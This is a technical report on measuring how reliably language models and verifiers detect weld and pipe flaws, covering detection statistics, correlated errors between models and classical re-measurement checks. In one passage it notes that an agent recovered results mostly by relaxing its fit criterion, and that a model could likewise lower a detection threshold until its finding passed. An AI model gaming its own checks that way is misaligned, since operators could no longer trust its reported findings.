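F1 is zero for a program that finds no flaws, but it treats all misses alike. Suppose two models each find 90 of 100 cracks and make ten false calls, so both have an F1 of 0.90. One misses the ten shortest cracks, all too small to matter before the next inspection, while the other misses ten of mixed sizes, including the longest. An operator might accept the first model and would have to reject the second. F1 also depends on how common flaws are in the test set.

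Average precision summarises a detector's precision at every level of recall, as the user lowers the confidence score needed to report a flaw. It is useful for comparing detectors during development, but an inspection in service runs at one fixed setting, and a good average does not guarantee a good result at that setting. The Department of Defense objects that the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots detections against false calls, does not account for flaw size or how rare flaws are.

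Developers can still use these scores to choose between models. Meyer and Holmes distinguish comparative studies, which need only show which of two inspections is better, from absolute studies, whose probability-of-detection values are used to calculate pipe failure. Some error in the values is acceptable when comparing inspections, but not when setting an inspection interval, because that calculation starts from a flaw size in millimetres.

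### How a test set can mislead

A test set of thousands of images can provide little evidence if many of them are near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a drone video or overlapping tiles cut from one X-ray. If a developer splits the images at random, some near-duplicates end up in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can score well by recognising a crack it has already seen. Keeping all images of one part in the same set avoids this. Lindgren rules out testing a model on its training data and accepts resampled data only if the statistical analysis accounts for the correlation.

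When several teams examine the same flaws, the number of observations can overstate the sample size. PINC recorded 100 observations of axial flaws, which run along the pipe, but Meyer and Holmes put the number of distinct axial flaws at ten or fewer. If 100 observations of ten flaws were independent and all were hits, the probability of detection (POD) would be at least 97% at 95% confidence. If all observations of a given flaw succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only ten trials, and the lower bound would fall to 74%. The correct bound usually lies between the two.

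Distinct flaws are necessary because flaws of the same size can produce quite different signals. Lindgren cites eddy current work in which the responses of equal-sized flaws varied by more than 20% of full screen height. Digital copies only partly solve this problem. Meyer and Holmes describe a trial that altered signals from a small number of real flaws to produce more than 60 virtual ones. The virtual flaws gave the analysts more cases to read but could not add new kinds of crack.

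Artificial flaws can also make a test too easy. A machined notch is usually straight and open and often reflects sound cleanly, while a real crack may be tight, branched or partly closed. Meyer and Holmes point out that saw cuts, notches and mechanical fatigue cracks do not reproduce the complex shape of stress corrosion cracks, a main concern in nuclear piping. Notches are still useful for checking that a scan covers the whole part.

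A good average can hide poor detection of rare flaw types. If a test set contains three examples of a rare type and the model finds all three, the result supports a POD of only 37% for that type at 95% confidence. Demonstrating 90% at the same confidence level for each of the 31 defect types in Quan's benchmark would require testing the model on 899 separate defects with no misses, even if all the defects of a type were the same size.

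Pooling data from different parts creates a related error. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, analysts pooled inspections of four different engine disks and got an a90/95 of 3.4 mm. The curves for the individual disks differed widely, and an analysis that allowed for those differences gave 20 mm. The smaller figure reflects how well the analysts knew the average of the four disks, but an operator needs to know what to expect from the next disk. DefectBench merges a dozen image collections, so it would need a check for differences between them before anyone used it to estimate POD.

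Finally, a test set loses value with use. Developers who see their errors adjust their methods until the score improves, and the gain may not carry over to real parts. The Department of Defense calls this a common practice that should stop, and reserves sets used this way for development. Published images pose a further risk for language models because developers may have unknowingly included them in the training data. EPRI keeps its test flaws secret, which protects against both problems but also prevents outsiders from checking the data.

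### Where testing reaches its limit

Much of engineering requires failure rates far below 1%. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined whether testing could establish such rates for software. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for t hours without one is exp(−λt). Showing at 95% confidence that λ is below one failure per billion hours therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

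Butler and Finelli argued that combining several programs does not avoid this problem, because failure rates can be multiplied only if the programs fail independently. Experiments had already found that programs written by separate teams sometimes failed on the same inputs. Proving independence at very low failure rates would require testing the combination for as long as a single program.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about its failure rate. A simple Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand gives it a t / (t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. Evidence about how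 the developers built the system can help, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Most inspection requirements are far from this limit. Demonstrating 90% POD at a given flaw size takes dozens of flaws, and demonstrating 99% takes hundreds. Aircraft parts can have a very low risk of failure with a POD of only 90%, because inspection is one of several protections. If one part in 10,000 has a crack of that size, an inspection that misses a tenth of those cracks leaves one cracked part in 100,000, and the next inspection may find the crack before it becomes critical.

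The argument does apply to strong claims about combined systems. Suppose a supplier says that a language model and its verifier each miss 1% of cracks, so only one crack in 10,000 is missed by both. Testing that figure directly would require 29,956 cracks without a miss, far more than any test programme is likely to make. Without such a test, the supplier needs evidence that the two fail independently. Very low false-call rates are easier to test because sound metal is plentiful, although someone still has to establish that it is sound.

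The limit also affects claims based on service experience. A model that has read 100,000 scans without a known miss may have had only a few cracks to find, and it may have missed some that nobody has discovered yet. If the supplier replaces the model, the old model's record is weak evidence about the new model.

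## How much can a second check improve a set of findings?

A verifier removes false calls but also discards some real flaws. A second search finds flaws that the first one missed but also adds false calls. If the two checks fail independently, simple arithmetic gives the size of both effects. Their failures are rarely independent, which makes the gain from a second search much smaller.

### Confirming and rejecting findings

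A flaw reaches the final list only if the proposer reports it and the verifier lets it through. *Retention* is the share of true findings that the verifier lets through, so

combined POD = proposer's POD × retention

The verifier cannot retain more than 100% of the flaws the proposer finds, so the combined probability of detection (POD) cannot exceed the proposer's. The formula does not assume that the proposer and verifier are independent. However, retention has to be measured on flaws that this proposer finds, because a verifier might retain 99% of large, obvious cracks but far fewer of the faint ones that a sensitive proposer also reports.

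The false-call rate shrinks in the same way:

combined false-call rate = proposer's false-call rate × (1 − share of false calls rejected)

Suppose an inspection covers 10,000 regions of weld, of which 20 contain a flaw. The proposer has a POD of 0.95 and raises a false call on 5% of the sound regions, so it produces 19 true findings and 499 false calls. A verifier that retains 98% of the true findings and rejects 90% of the false calls leaves about 18.6 true findings and 50 false calls. Precision rises from 3.7% to 27%, while POD falls from 0.95 to 0.931. Over 100 such inspections, the proposer would miss 100 flaws and the verifier would discard another 38.

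The verifier multiplies the odds that a finding is real by the share of real findings it keeps divided by the share of false calls it lets through, here 0.98 / 0.10 = 9.8. Most of the findings it passes are still false, because the odds started at 19 to 499. To reach 90% precision while keeping the same share of real findings, it would have to reject 99.6% of the false calls. The X-ray system that Liu and colleagues built also lost some real findings in exchange for removing false calls, but on a much smaller scale.

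Each added verifier removes more false calls but also lowers POD. A second verifier with the same error rates as the first, making independent errors, would cut the false calls to five and POD to 0.912. A third would lower POD to 0.894, which would fail a 90% requirement that the proposer met alone.

Losing true findings also shortens inspection intervals, because it raises a90. The earlier POD curve has an a90 of 2.0 mm. If the verifier retains 98% of true findings at every size, a90 rises to about 2.07 mm, and at 92% retention it rises to 2.5 mm. Below 90% retention there is no a90, because the combined curve never reaches 90%. A real verifier would probably retain large flaws more often than small ones, so an operator needs to know retention by flaw size. Even for one size, showing 98% retention at 95% confidence takes 149 true findings with no wrong rejections.

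### Referring doubtful findings

A verifier that must confirm or reject every finding has to guess when the evidence is unclear. Allowing it to refer such findings to a person or to a further test gives

combined POD = proposer's POD × (share confirmed + share referred × next reviewer's retention)

Suppose the verifier confirms 90% of the true findings, refers 9.5% to a person and rejects 0.5%. It confirms 3% of the false calls, refers 22% and rejects 75%. The person then receives about 112 findings, two of them real. If that person keeps 95% of the real findings and rejects 90% of the false ones, the final POD is 0.941, with 26 false calls. Both figures are better than the two-way verifier's, but they require 112 manual reviews. They also depend on the reviewer judging each case independently, and people often defer to a machine's output.

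Referral reduces the loss but cannot raise POD above the proposer's 0.95 unless it leads to a new scan, since a technician who rescans part of a weld may find a flaw that was not on the list. A supplier should report the referral rate together with retention, because a verifier that refers every finding never rejects a real flaw but doesn't decide any of the findings either.

### Searching the data again

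A second full search, as in double reading, can add flaws that the first one missed. If the final list includes everything that either search reports, it omits only the flaws that both miss. For independent searches,

combined POD = 1 − (1 − POD₁) × (1 − POD₂)

Suppose we add a second, independent search with a probability of detection (POD) of 0.90 to a first search with a POD of 0.95. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of the flaws, so POD rises to 0.995. The second search removes nine-tenths of the first's misses even though its own POD is lower. If each search has a false-call rate of 5%, adding the second nearly doubles the false calls.

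| Arrangement, assuming independent errors | POD | Flaws reported, of 20 | False calls | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 0.950 | 19.0 | 499 | 3.7% |
| Proposer, then verifier | 0.931 | 18.6 | 50 | 27% |
| Two searches, reporting what either finds | 0.995 | 19.9 | 973 | 2.0% |
| Two searches, reporting what either finds, then verifier | 0.975 | 19.5 | 97 | 17% |
| Two searches, reporting only what both find | 0.855 | 17.1 | 25 | 41% |

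The fourth arrangement improves on the proposer in both respects, because the second search finds more additional flaws than the verifier discards. The last arrangement is easy to adopt by accident. If two analysts compare notes and drop whatever only one of them reported, they are using the second search as a strict verifier, and POD falls below that of either analyst.

### When both searches miss the same flaws

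The 0.995 figure depends on independence. If q₁ and q₂ are the miss rates of the two searches and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = q₁q₂ + ρ × √(q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂))

With miss rates of 0.05 and 0.10 and a correlation of 0.3, the probability that both searches miss a flaw is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.065, or about 0.025. POD is therefore 0.975, compared with 0.995 if the misses were independent, and five times as many flaws go undetected. The second search finds about half of the flaws that the first missed, instead of nine-tenths. A verifier that retains 98% of true findings then lowers POD to 0.956, barely above the 0.95 that the proposer achieves alone.

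Correlation also makes agreement weaker evidence that a finding is real. If the two searches' false calls have a correlation of 0.3 as well, the searches agree on about 167 false calls instead of 25, and the precision of the findings both report drops from 41% to about 9%.

Two searches can fail together without any contact between them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why, for programs that different people write to the same specification. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If a project picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

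chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs fail, assuming independent failures. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same reasoning applies to flaws. Suppose 90% of cracks are easy and a search misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and a search misses 55%. Suppose also that two such searches are independent within each group. The average miss rate is 10%, so if the searches were independent across all cracks, both would miss 1% of them. They actually both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, which means their misses have a correlation of 0.25.

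In this example, one search misses 10% of the cracks, a majority vote among three searches misses 6.4%, and a vote among five misses 6.0%. Adding more voters raises the miss rate back towards 10%, because a large vote eventually finds every easy crack and misses every hard one. Eckhardt and Lee asked whether there might be a best number of versions, and in this example it is five.

They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the problem, since the chance of a shared failure varies from one input to another. The correlation might be 0.3 over all flaws but much higher for tight, branched cracks. A second search helps more if it tends to miss different flaws from the first. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be zero or even negative. For example, a crack parallel to an ultrasonic beam may return little echo but still divert an eddy current.

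### The experiment by Knight and Leveson

N-version programming runs several separately written programs on the same input and takes the majority answer. Its reliability calculations assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, all from the same specification. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and the researchers then ran each program on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed.

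Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. The published test statistic implies that this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities.

Some of the faults show how people working separately can make the same mistake. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This method is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the first point can lie between the other two. Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

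Knight and Leveson warn that a result from one problem cannot be generalised to all software, and that it does not make N-version programming useless. Some of the method's proponents criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they answered that critics had described their work inaccurately.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Agents using each of 23 language models wrote a program in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs used the wrong circle in the same two geometric conditions.

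Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. These averages can mislead, because one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and two sound partners can easily outvote it. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting therefore removed all the failures caused by common faults when at least two of a group's members were free of those faults, and almost none otherwise.

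### How similar are the errors of language models?

Researchers have since measured shared errors between language models in several fields, but none of the measurements used inspection data. They can suggest the size of the problem, but they cannot provide the error correlation for a real inspection system.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. Buying the two best models may therefore not give an operator two independent checks. These agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often both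 are wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. Weaker models in the vote explain part of that gap. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not reliably identify which one.

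Results on images are closer to inspection. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about everyday pictures. The correlation between two models' scores on individual questions averaged 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. By one measure of how much the models vary, all 17 together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. With correlations this high, a second model might add little in the example of the two searches.

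| Correlation between misses | Found by the second search, of 50 flaws the first missed | Combined POD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 0.975 |
| 0.53 | 10 | 0.960 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0.951 |

With these two miss rates, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.69, at which point the second search misses everything that the first one missed.

Results for generated code are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style.

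### What two checks can share

Of the things that can make two checks miss the same flaws, shared data is the hardest to remove. If gating or shrinking an image removes a flaw, every model that receives the image will miss it. If 3% of flaws leave no visible trace in a recording, no number of searches of that recording can raise the probability of detection (POD) above 0.97. Finding those flaws requires going back to the raw data or taking a new measurement.

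Shared training data can give separate models the same expectations. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six cases in which three separately trained vision-language models gave the same confident wrong answer while making little use of the image. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the failure, so the cases do not show how common it is. In inspection, two models that have both learned that weld roots produce harmless echoes might dismiss the same crack.

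Forecasting errors also suggest that language models share expectations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites for human forecasters. Events that surprise everyone raise both correlations, but they do not obviously explain the difference.

Using the same model twice leaves even less room for disagreement. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined an automatic checker that marked eight answers from one small model to each question. When the checker misjudged one answer, it tended to misjudge the others too, with a correlation of 0.53. The effective number of independent cases is

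n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

If an operator has a model reword a finding several times and submits each version to the same verifier, the later attempts will probably add little information.

Changing the form of the task helps somewhat. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate descriptions of programs into formal logic. When the two translations in a pair used different formal languages, the rate at which they shared the same wrong meaning fell from 25% to 22% on one benchmark and from 10% to 6% on another. Showing a second model a different view of the same weld might help to a similar degree, but this would need testing.

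### Reading an analysis or repeating it

A verifier also becomes dependent on the proposer when it reads the proposer's reasoning. In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of review with an independent analysis. Their system builds test questions from financial, legal and other professional documents. One AI agent writes a reference analysis, and another derives the conclusions from the same evidence without seeing the first agent's analysis. A third agent compares the two and rechecks the evidence, in case both rest on the same mistaken premise.

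The comparison used 133 defects that independent reproduction had exposed, 56 in finance and 77 in law. The researchers gave the uncorrected analyses to an inspector, a language model that read each analysis with its evidence and looked for errors. A second inspector then read the first one's report and looked again. Both inspectors used the same model that had built the analyses and had the same computing budget as the reproducer. Together, they correctly identified 76 of the defects (57%), flagged the right item for the wrong reason in 15 cases, and missed 42. Correcting 29 of the missed defects had required changing the main conclusion.

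This design favours reproduction because it counts only defects that reproduction had already exposed. The inspectors may have caught others that reproduction missed. They found most of the numerical errors and missing evidence, but they missed 16 of 28 cases in which the analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer, and 7 of 12 conclusions that went beyond the evidence. A reviewer faces the same difficulty with a report that convincingly explains an echo as weld geometry, since each step can look sound while the signal fits a crack equally well.

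Independent reproduction can also miss errors. In one banking example, the reproducer confirmed an answer from the evidence it received, although another permitted source supported a different answer. A second analyst who receives only the first analyst's gated views could make the same kind of error. After all of VADE's checks, human experts still found substantive problems in 12 of 186 finance tasks.

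When checking a single finding, an operator can get part of the benefit of a second full search without running one. The verifier would receive only the location and record what it sees there before learning the proposed flaw type, size or explanation. Including some sound locations would keep the verifier from inferring a flaw just because it was asked to check.

### Measuring dependence on seeded flaws

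Operators can measure dependence with seeded flaws, which are known flaws that organisers place in the test material. Both searches examine the same flaws without access to each other's results, and the organisers count the misses. Nogueira and colleagues use a formula that carries over directly. If the first search misses F₁ of T flaws and the second misses F₂, then

expected number of shared misses under independence = F₁ × F₂ / T

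Suppose there are 400 flaws, of which the first search misses 20 and the second misses 40. If the misses were independent, we would expect the searches to share two. If they share ten, the excess is about six standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance, and the correlation is 0.31. The combined probability of detection (POD) can be calculated directly from the count, without the correlation. Together the two searches find 390 of the 400 flaws, or 97.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 95% to 99%.

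A much smaller test would reveal little about whether the two searches tend to miss the same flaws. With 60 flaws and the same miss rates, one search would miss three and the other six. On average, they would share 0.3 misses if their misses were independent and about 1.5 if the correlation were 0.3. But independent searches would share at least one miss in 28% of such tests, and correlated searches might share none. Using harder flaws would produce more misses to compare, but the result would apply only to flaws of that kind.

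The organisers should compare misses within narrow ranges of flaw size as well as overall. Nearly every search misses small flaws more often than large ones, so pooling all sizes produces a correlation even if the searches are independent at each size. Nogueira and colleagues separate ordinary tests from edge cases for a similar reason. If the correlation disappears within each size range, engineers can combine the two POD curves size by size as though the searches were independent. If it remains, something other than size, such as shape or orientation, makes the same flaws hard for both searches to find.

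A verifier should also be tested on false calls from the proposer it will check. Suppose it rejects 90% of another system's false calls but only 60% of this proposer's, because the same weld echoes mislead both the verifier and the proposer. In the original example, it would leave 200 false calls instead of 50, and precision would be 8.5% instead of 27%. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a suitable test design for medical images. It pairs every model that produces answers with every model that checks them, without showing the checker which model wrote each answer. It then uses only the wrong answers to test whether a model accepts its own errors more often than those of other models.

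Seeded flaws can reveal dependence between checks of the size seen in these studies. At very low miss rates, however, ruling out dependence would take an impractical number of seeded flaws, as Butler and Finelli argued about tests of software.

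## Which findings can classical algorithms and physical measurement check?

A classical algorithm applies rules that an engineer wrote to the recorded signal, so it doesn't share a language model's learned expectations about what a weld echo usually means. It can check whether there is a signal at the stated place, how large the flaw is and whether that size exceeds a written limit. A new physical measurement can also expose errors in the recording. Neither can check a claim whose terms are undefined, such as "severity high".

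### Turning a finding into numbers

The first step is to convert the finding from a sentence into fixed fields that a program can test. For the invented pipe-weld finding, these would include the scan file, the channel (the probe and beam angle that recorded the signal), the position (210 mm clockwise from the top mark), the flaw type, the length (30 mm) and the depth (2.4 mm from the inner surface).

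A program can catch some errors from a finding's fields alone, such as a position greater than the pipe's circumference or a crack deeper than the wall. If a field is missing, the program should return the finding instead of guessing the value, because a wrong guess about the zero mark would send every later test to the wrong place.

The program then retrieves the original waveforms around the stated position, including any that the gates cut from the model's image. It has to search a window because models often give only a rough location, but a wider window makes an accidental match more likely. If harmless echoes occur at random about every 400 mm along a weld, a window of 20 mm on either side has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a window of 100 mm on either side has a 39% chance.

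### Testing the signal

The usual first test compares the echo's amplitude with a calibrated threshold. Suppose a reference reflector gives an echo at 80% of screen height and the procedure sets the threshold at half that, 40%. An echo at 35% fails. But if the nearby noise averages 8%, the echo is more than four times as strong as the noise, or about 13 decibels above it. The amplitude test alone would reject this clear signal, so a verifier should refer a finding when the amplitude and signal-to-noise tests disagree.

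A real reflector should also appear at several neighbouring scan positions, with an arrival time that changes smoothly as the probes pass it. These arrival times form an arc, whereas an isolated noise spike does not. *Enhancing sizing resolution and off-axis flaw depth accuracy* (Al-Ataby and Al-Nuaimy, 2010) fits a curve to this arc. The program can then look for the reflector from other beam angles and compare its position with known geometry, such as the weld root.

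| Test | Why a real flaw can fail | Why a harmless signal can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | The flaw is tilted and reflects sound away from the probe | The weld root reflects sound strongly |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Coarse grains in the metal raise the noise | A noise spike can be far above the average noise |
| Neighbouring positions | The flaw is shorter than a few scan steps | The root runs the whole length of the weld |
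| Other beam angles | Only one angle catches the flaw | Some artefacts appear in several views |
| Known geometry | The crack started at the weld root | The real weld differs from its drawing |

The test from other beam angles is hard to set up well. Gauthier, Painchaud-April and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Alternative to Time of Flight Diffraction*, cut four notches, each 5 mm high, into a steel plate and imaged them along several sound paths. Some views showed mostly strong artefacts. For the most tilted notch, a standard imaging method gave a height of 7.1 mm in one view and 2.0 mm in another, and the researchers discarded both values because they could not identify the notch's tips. Requiring every view to agree would have rejected this real notch, and accepting any single view would let artefacts through, so engineers have to decide in advance which views should show the claimed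 type of flaw.

Cracks often start at the weld root, so an echo from the root's expected position is not enough reason to reject a finding. A program can compare the signal with every earlier scan of the weld. Analysts at Palisades looked back only to the most recent earlier scan and missed growth that a full comparison could have revealed.

### Calculating a crack's depth

Echo strength is a poor guide to a flaw's size because it also depends on the flaw's angle and on losses along the sound's path. Time-of-flight diffraction uses arrival times instead. Two probes sit on opposite sides of the weld, one sending sound and one receiving it. The tip of a crack scatters the sound in many directions, and some of it reaches the receiver.

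If the tip lies midway between the probes, the sound travels along two equal legs. Each leg is the long side of a right-angled triangle whose horizontal side is half the distance between the probes, so

tip depth = √[(c × t / 2)² − (s / 2)²]

Here c is the speed of sound in the metal, t is the travel time in the metal and s is the distance between the probes. To get t, the program subtracts the time the sound spends in the probes' plastic wedges from the recorded time.

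Gauthier and colleagues placed the probes 69.8 mm apart on a 19 mm plate in which sound travels at 5.953 mm per microsecond. Suppose a technician uses the same set-up on the pipe weld in the invented finding, where the wall is also 19 mm thick and its curvature is too slight to matter. Suppose also that the tip echo arrives after 13.10 microseconds.

- Length of each leg: 5.953 × 13.10 / 2 = 38.99 mm
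- Depth of the tip below the outer surface: √(38.99² − 34.9²) = 17.4 mm
- Depth of the crack from the inner surface: 19.0 − 17.4 = 1.6 mm

The crack depth in the model's output was 2.4 mm. A crack that deep would have produced an echo at 12.98 microseconds, 0.12 microseconds earlier. Gauthier and colleagues recorded 100 samples per microsecond, so the two echoes would be about 12 samples apart, which is enough to distinguish them.

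The calculated depth is below the 2.0 mm limit, but the program should not pass the weld yet, because the formula assumes that the tip is midway between the probes. Al-Ataby and Al-Nuaimy show that a tip to one side is closer to the outer surface than the formula gives, so the formula understates the depth of a crack growing from the inner surface. For the same arrival time, the crack would be 1.8 mm deep if the tip were 5 mm off centre, and 2.2 mm deep, over the limit, if it were 10 mm off centre. The model's 2.4 mm would be correct if the tip were just under 12 mm off centre. The arc across neighbouring scan positions, or a second scan across the weld, can show how far off centre the tip is.

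If the program used a speed of sound 1% too low, it would put the tip at 16.5 mm and the crack's depth at 2.5 mm. It would also put the back wall, whose echo arrives at 13.35 microseconds, at 18.2 mm instead of 19.0 mm. Measuring the crack from this calculated back wall gives 1.7 mm, so the error mostly cancels out. A technician who saw the wrong wall thickness would also know to check the calibration.

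The echoes also provide some evidence about the flaw's type. Baker Hughes explains in *What is time of flight diffraction (TOFD) in ultrasonic testing?* that the echo from a flaw's upper edge is inverted relative to the lateral wave, which runs along the surface between the probes. A crack open to a surface also changes the signal from that surface. The claimed crack should therefore produce an inverted tip echo and a disturbed back-wall echo. A second echo from a lower tip would suggest a buried flaw, and the acceptance standard Baker Hughes cites allows buried flaws to be larger.

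The calculation's accuracy depends on the flaw. Gauthier and colleagues measured their 5 mm notches as 5.24 to 5.37 mm high. For 150 real weld defects, Al-Ataby and Al-Nuaimy reported height errors within 1 mm for most types, but within 3 mm for surface-breaking cracks, whose echoes merge with those from the surfaces. An error of up to 0.4 mm would leave the 1.6 mm crack within the limit. If the error could be as large as 1 mm, the true depth could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.6 mm, a range that includes the model's figure. The program should decide only when the whole range of possible depths falls on one side of the limit, and refer the finding otherwise.

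The method also has blind areas. In steel plates up to 25 mm thick, the lateral wave usually hides echoes from the top 4 to 8 mm, and the back-wall echo hides those from just under 1 mm at the bottom. If a claimed flaw lies in one of these areas and the program finds no echo, it should report that it could not check the finding.

### Applying the written limit

Once the program has a reliable size, it can compare that size with a numerical limit. It should take the limit from a table that an engineer has approved for the type of weld being inspected, not from the rule that the model cites.

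The proposed US rule *Pipeline Safety Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines* (Federal Register, 2026) would set such a limit for gas pipelines. It would require an immediate response to a crack if its depth is at least 70% of the wall thickness, or if its failure pressure ratio is 1.1 or less. The ratio is the pressure at which engineers predict the pipe will fail, divided by the maximum allowable operating pressure. In a 9.5 mm wall, a crack 7.0 mm deep reaches 74% and needs an immediate response. A crack 6.4 mm deep reaches 67%, so it needs an immediate response only if its failure pressure ratio is 1.1 or less.

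A program can use a rule like this to calculate how urgent a repair is. But it cannot test "severity high" if no document defines "high", or choose between repair and closer monitoring if the procedure leaves that choice to an engineer.

Software should compare a measurement with its limit using a fixed rule rather than a language model. In *FactCheXcker*, Heiman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that re-measures quantities in machine-written chest X-ray reports. They found GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, could not reliably tell whether a measurement was above or below a threshold, so they used a fixed rule instead. Newer models may do better, but a fixed rule is simpler and always gives the same answer for the same measurement.

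### Systems that re-measure a model's claims

In FactCheXcker, a language model reads the report and lists the quantities to re-measure. It then writes a short program that calls separate measuring tools, and the system puts the results into the report. Heiman and colleagues tested it on the distance between the end of a breathing tube and the point where the windpipe divides. Their fixed rule requires this distance to be 3 to 7 cm.

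Across 11 models that write reports, the average error in distance fell from 1.93 cm to 0.82 cm after a measuring tool corrected their figures. Part of the gain may come from filling gaps, because the scoring treated a missing distance as 0 cm. The tool had an average error of 0.94 cm in its own test, which limited how much it could help an accurate model. The error of one model, RadFM, rose from 0.65 cm to 1.04 cm. A safer design would replace a model's figure only when the disagreement is larger than the tool's known error. Radiologists reviewed 20 failures and found that the tool had measured the wrong tube in 12, haze had hidden the landmark in seven, and one image was rotated.

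*ADClaw* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart for manufactured products. Its agent, built on the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, forms a hypothesis about a defect, such as a missing screw, then writes code to test it. The code can outline a part, look for unusual areas within the outline and measure how far the part differs from sound examples. The system keeps each result for later tests. In one case, the agent found that all the expected parts were present, dropped the missing-screw hypothesis and identified a broken washer.

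ADClaw accepts a hypothesis only if enough tools return usable results and their weighted average score exceeds a threshold. The results must also agree on score, location and label, any required supporting evidence must be present, and no veto may apply. However, the location test passes automatically when fewer than two tools report a location, and the label test works the same way.

On MMAD, the multiple-choice benchmark that *RobustMAD* criticised, Qwen alone scored 76.1%. Running the tools in a fixed order raised this to 78.7%, letting the model choose among them gave 80.3%, and the full ADClaw system reached 82.1%. Its accuracy at telling defective products from sound ones rose from 65% to 75%. ADClaw was tested only on images and 3D scans of products, so the results don't show how it would perform on ultrasonic data. The same model proposes the defect and designs the test, so misunderstanding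 a part can affect both.

In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Ogawa, 2026), a fixed script calculated an optical property from measurements of 203 thin films. GPT-5.6 Sol could only accept the result, make small changes to preset settings or return no value. The script produced values for 183 films, and the model accepted them all. Of the 20 films for which the script failed, the model recovered values for 16 by adjusting the settings and returned no value for the other four.

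In nine of the 16 recoveries, the agent only relaxed the required quality of fit. In inspection, the same freedom could let a model lower a detection threshold until its finding passed, so an operator should fix the threshold in advance. Wakabayashi and Ogawa note that they did not test whether the agent would detect a value that the script calculated successfully but that made no physical sense.

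### Going back to the part

A classical algorithm recalculates a finding from the same recording the model used. If the encoder slipped by 10 mm, the model and the algorithm can agree on a position that is 10 mm off. If the probe lost contact with the metal, a flaw may have left no signal to analyse. The only way to find such errors is to measure again.

A second inspection method is often the cheapest way to check a reported flaw, provided that it can detect that flaw. An eddy current probe on the outside of a thick steel pipe would not normally detect a crack at the inner surface, and an X-ray can miss a tight crack that lies across the beam. Finding nothing in either case is weak evidence that the metal is sound.

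Sectioning gives the most direct evidence. A laboratory cuts the part open, polishes the cut face and examines it under a microscope. This can show whether the flaw is a crack or a pore and often indicates what caused it. Calculations from echo times can't establish either. But sectioning destroys the part, and a single cut shows a crack's depth at only one point along its length.

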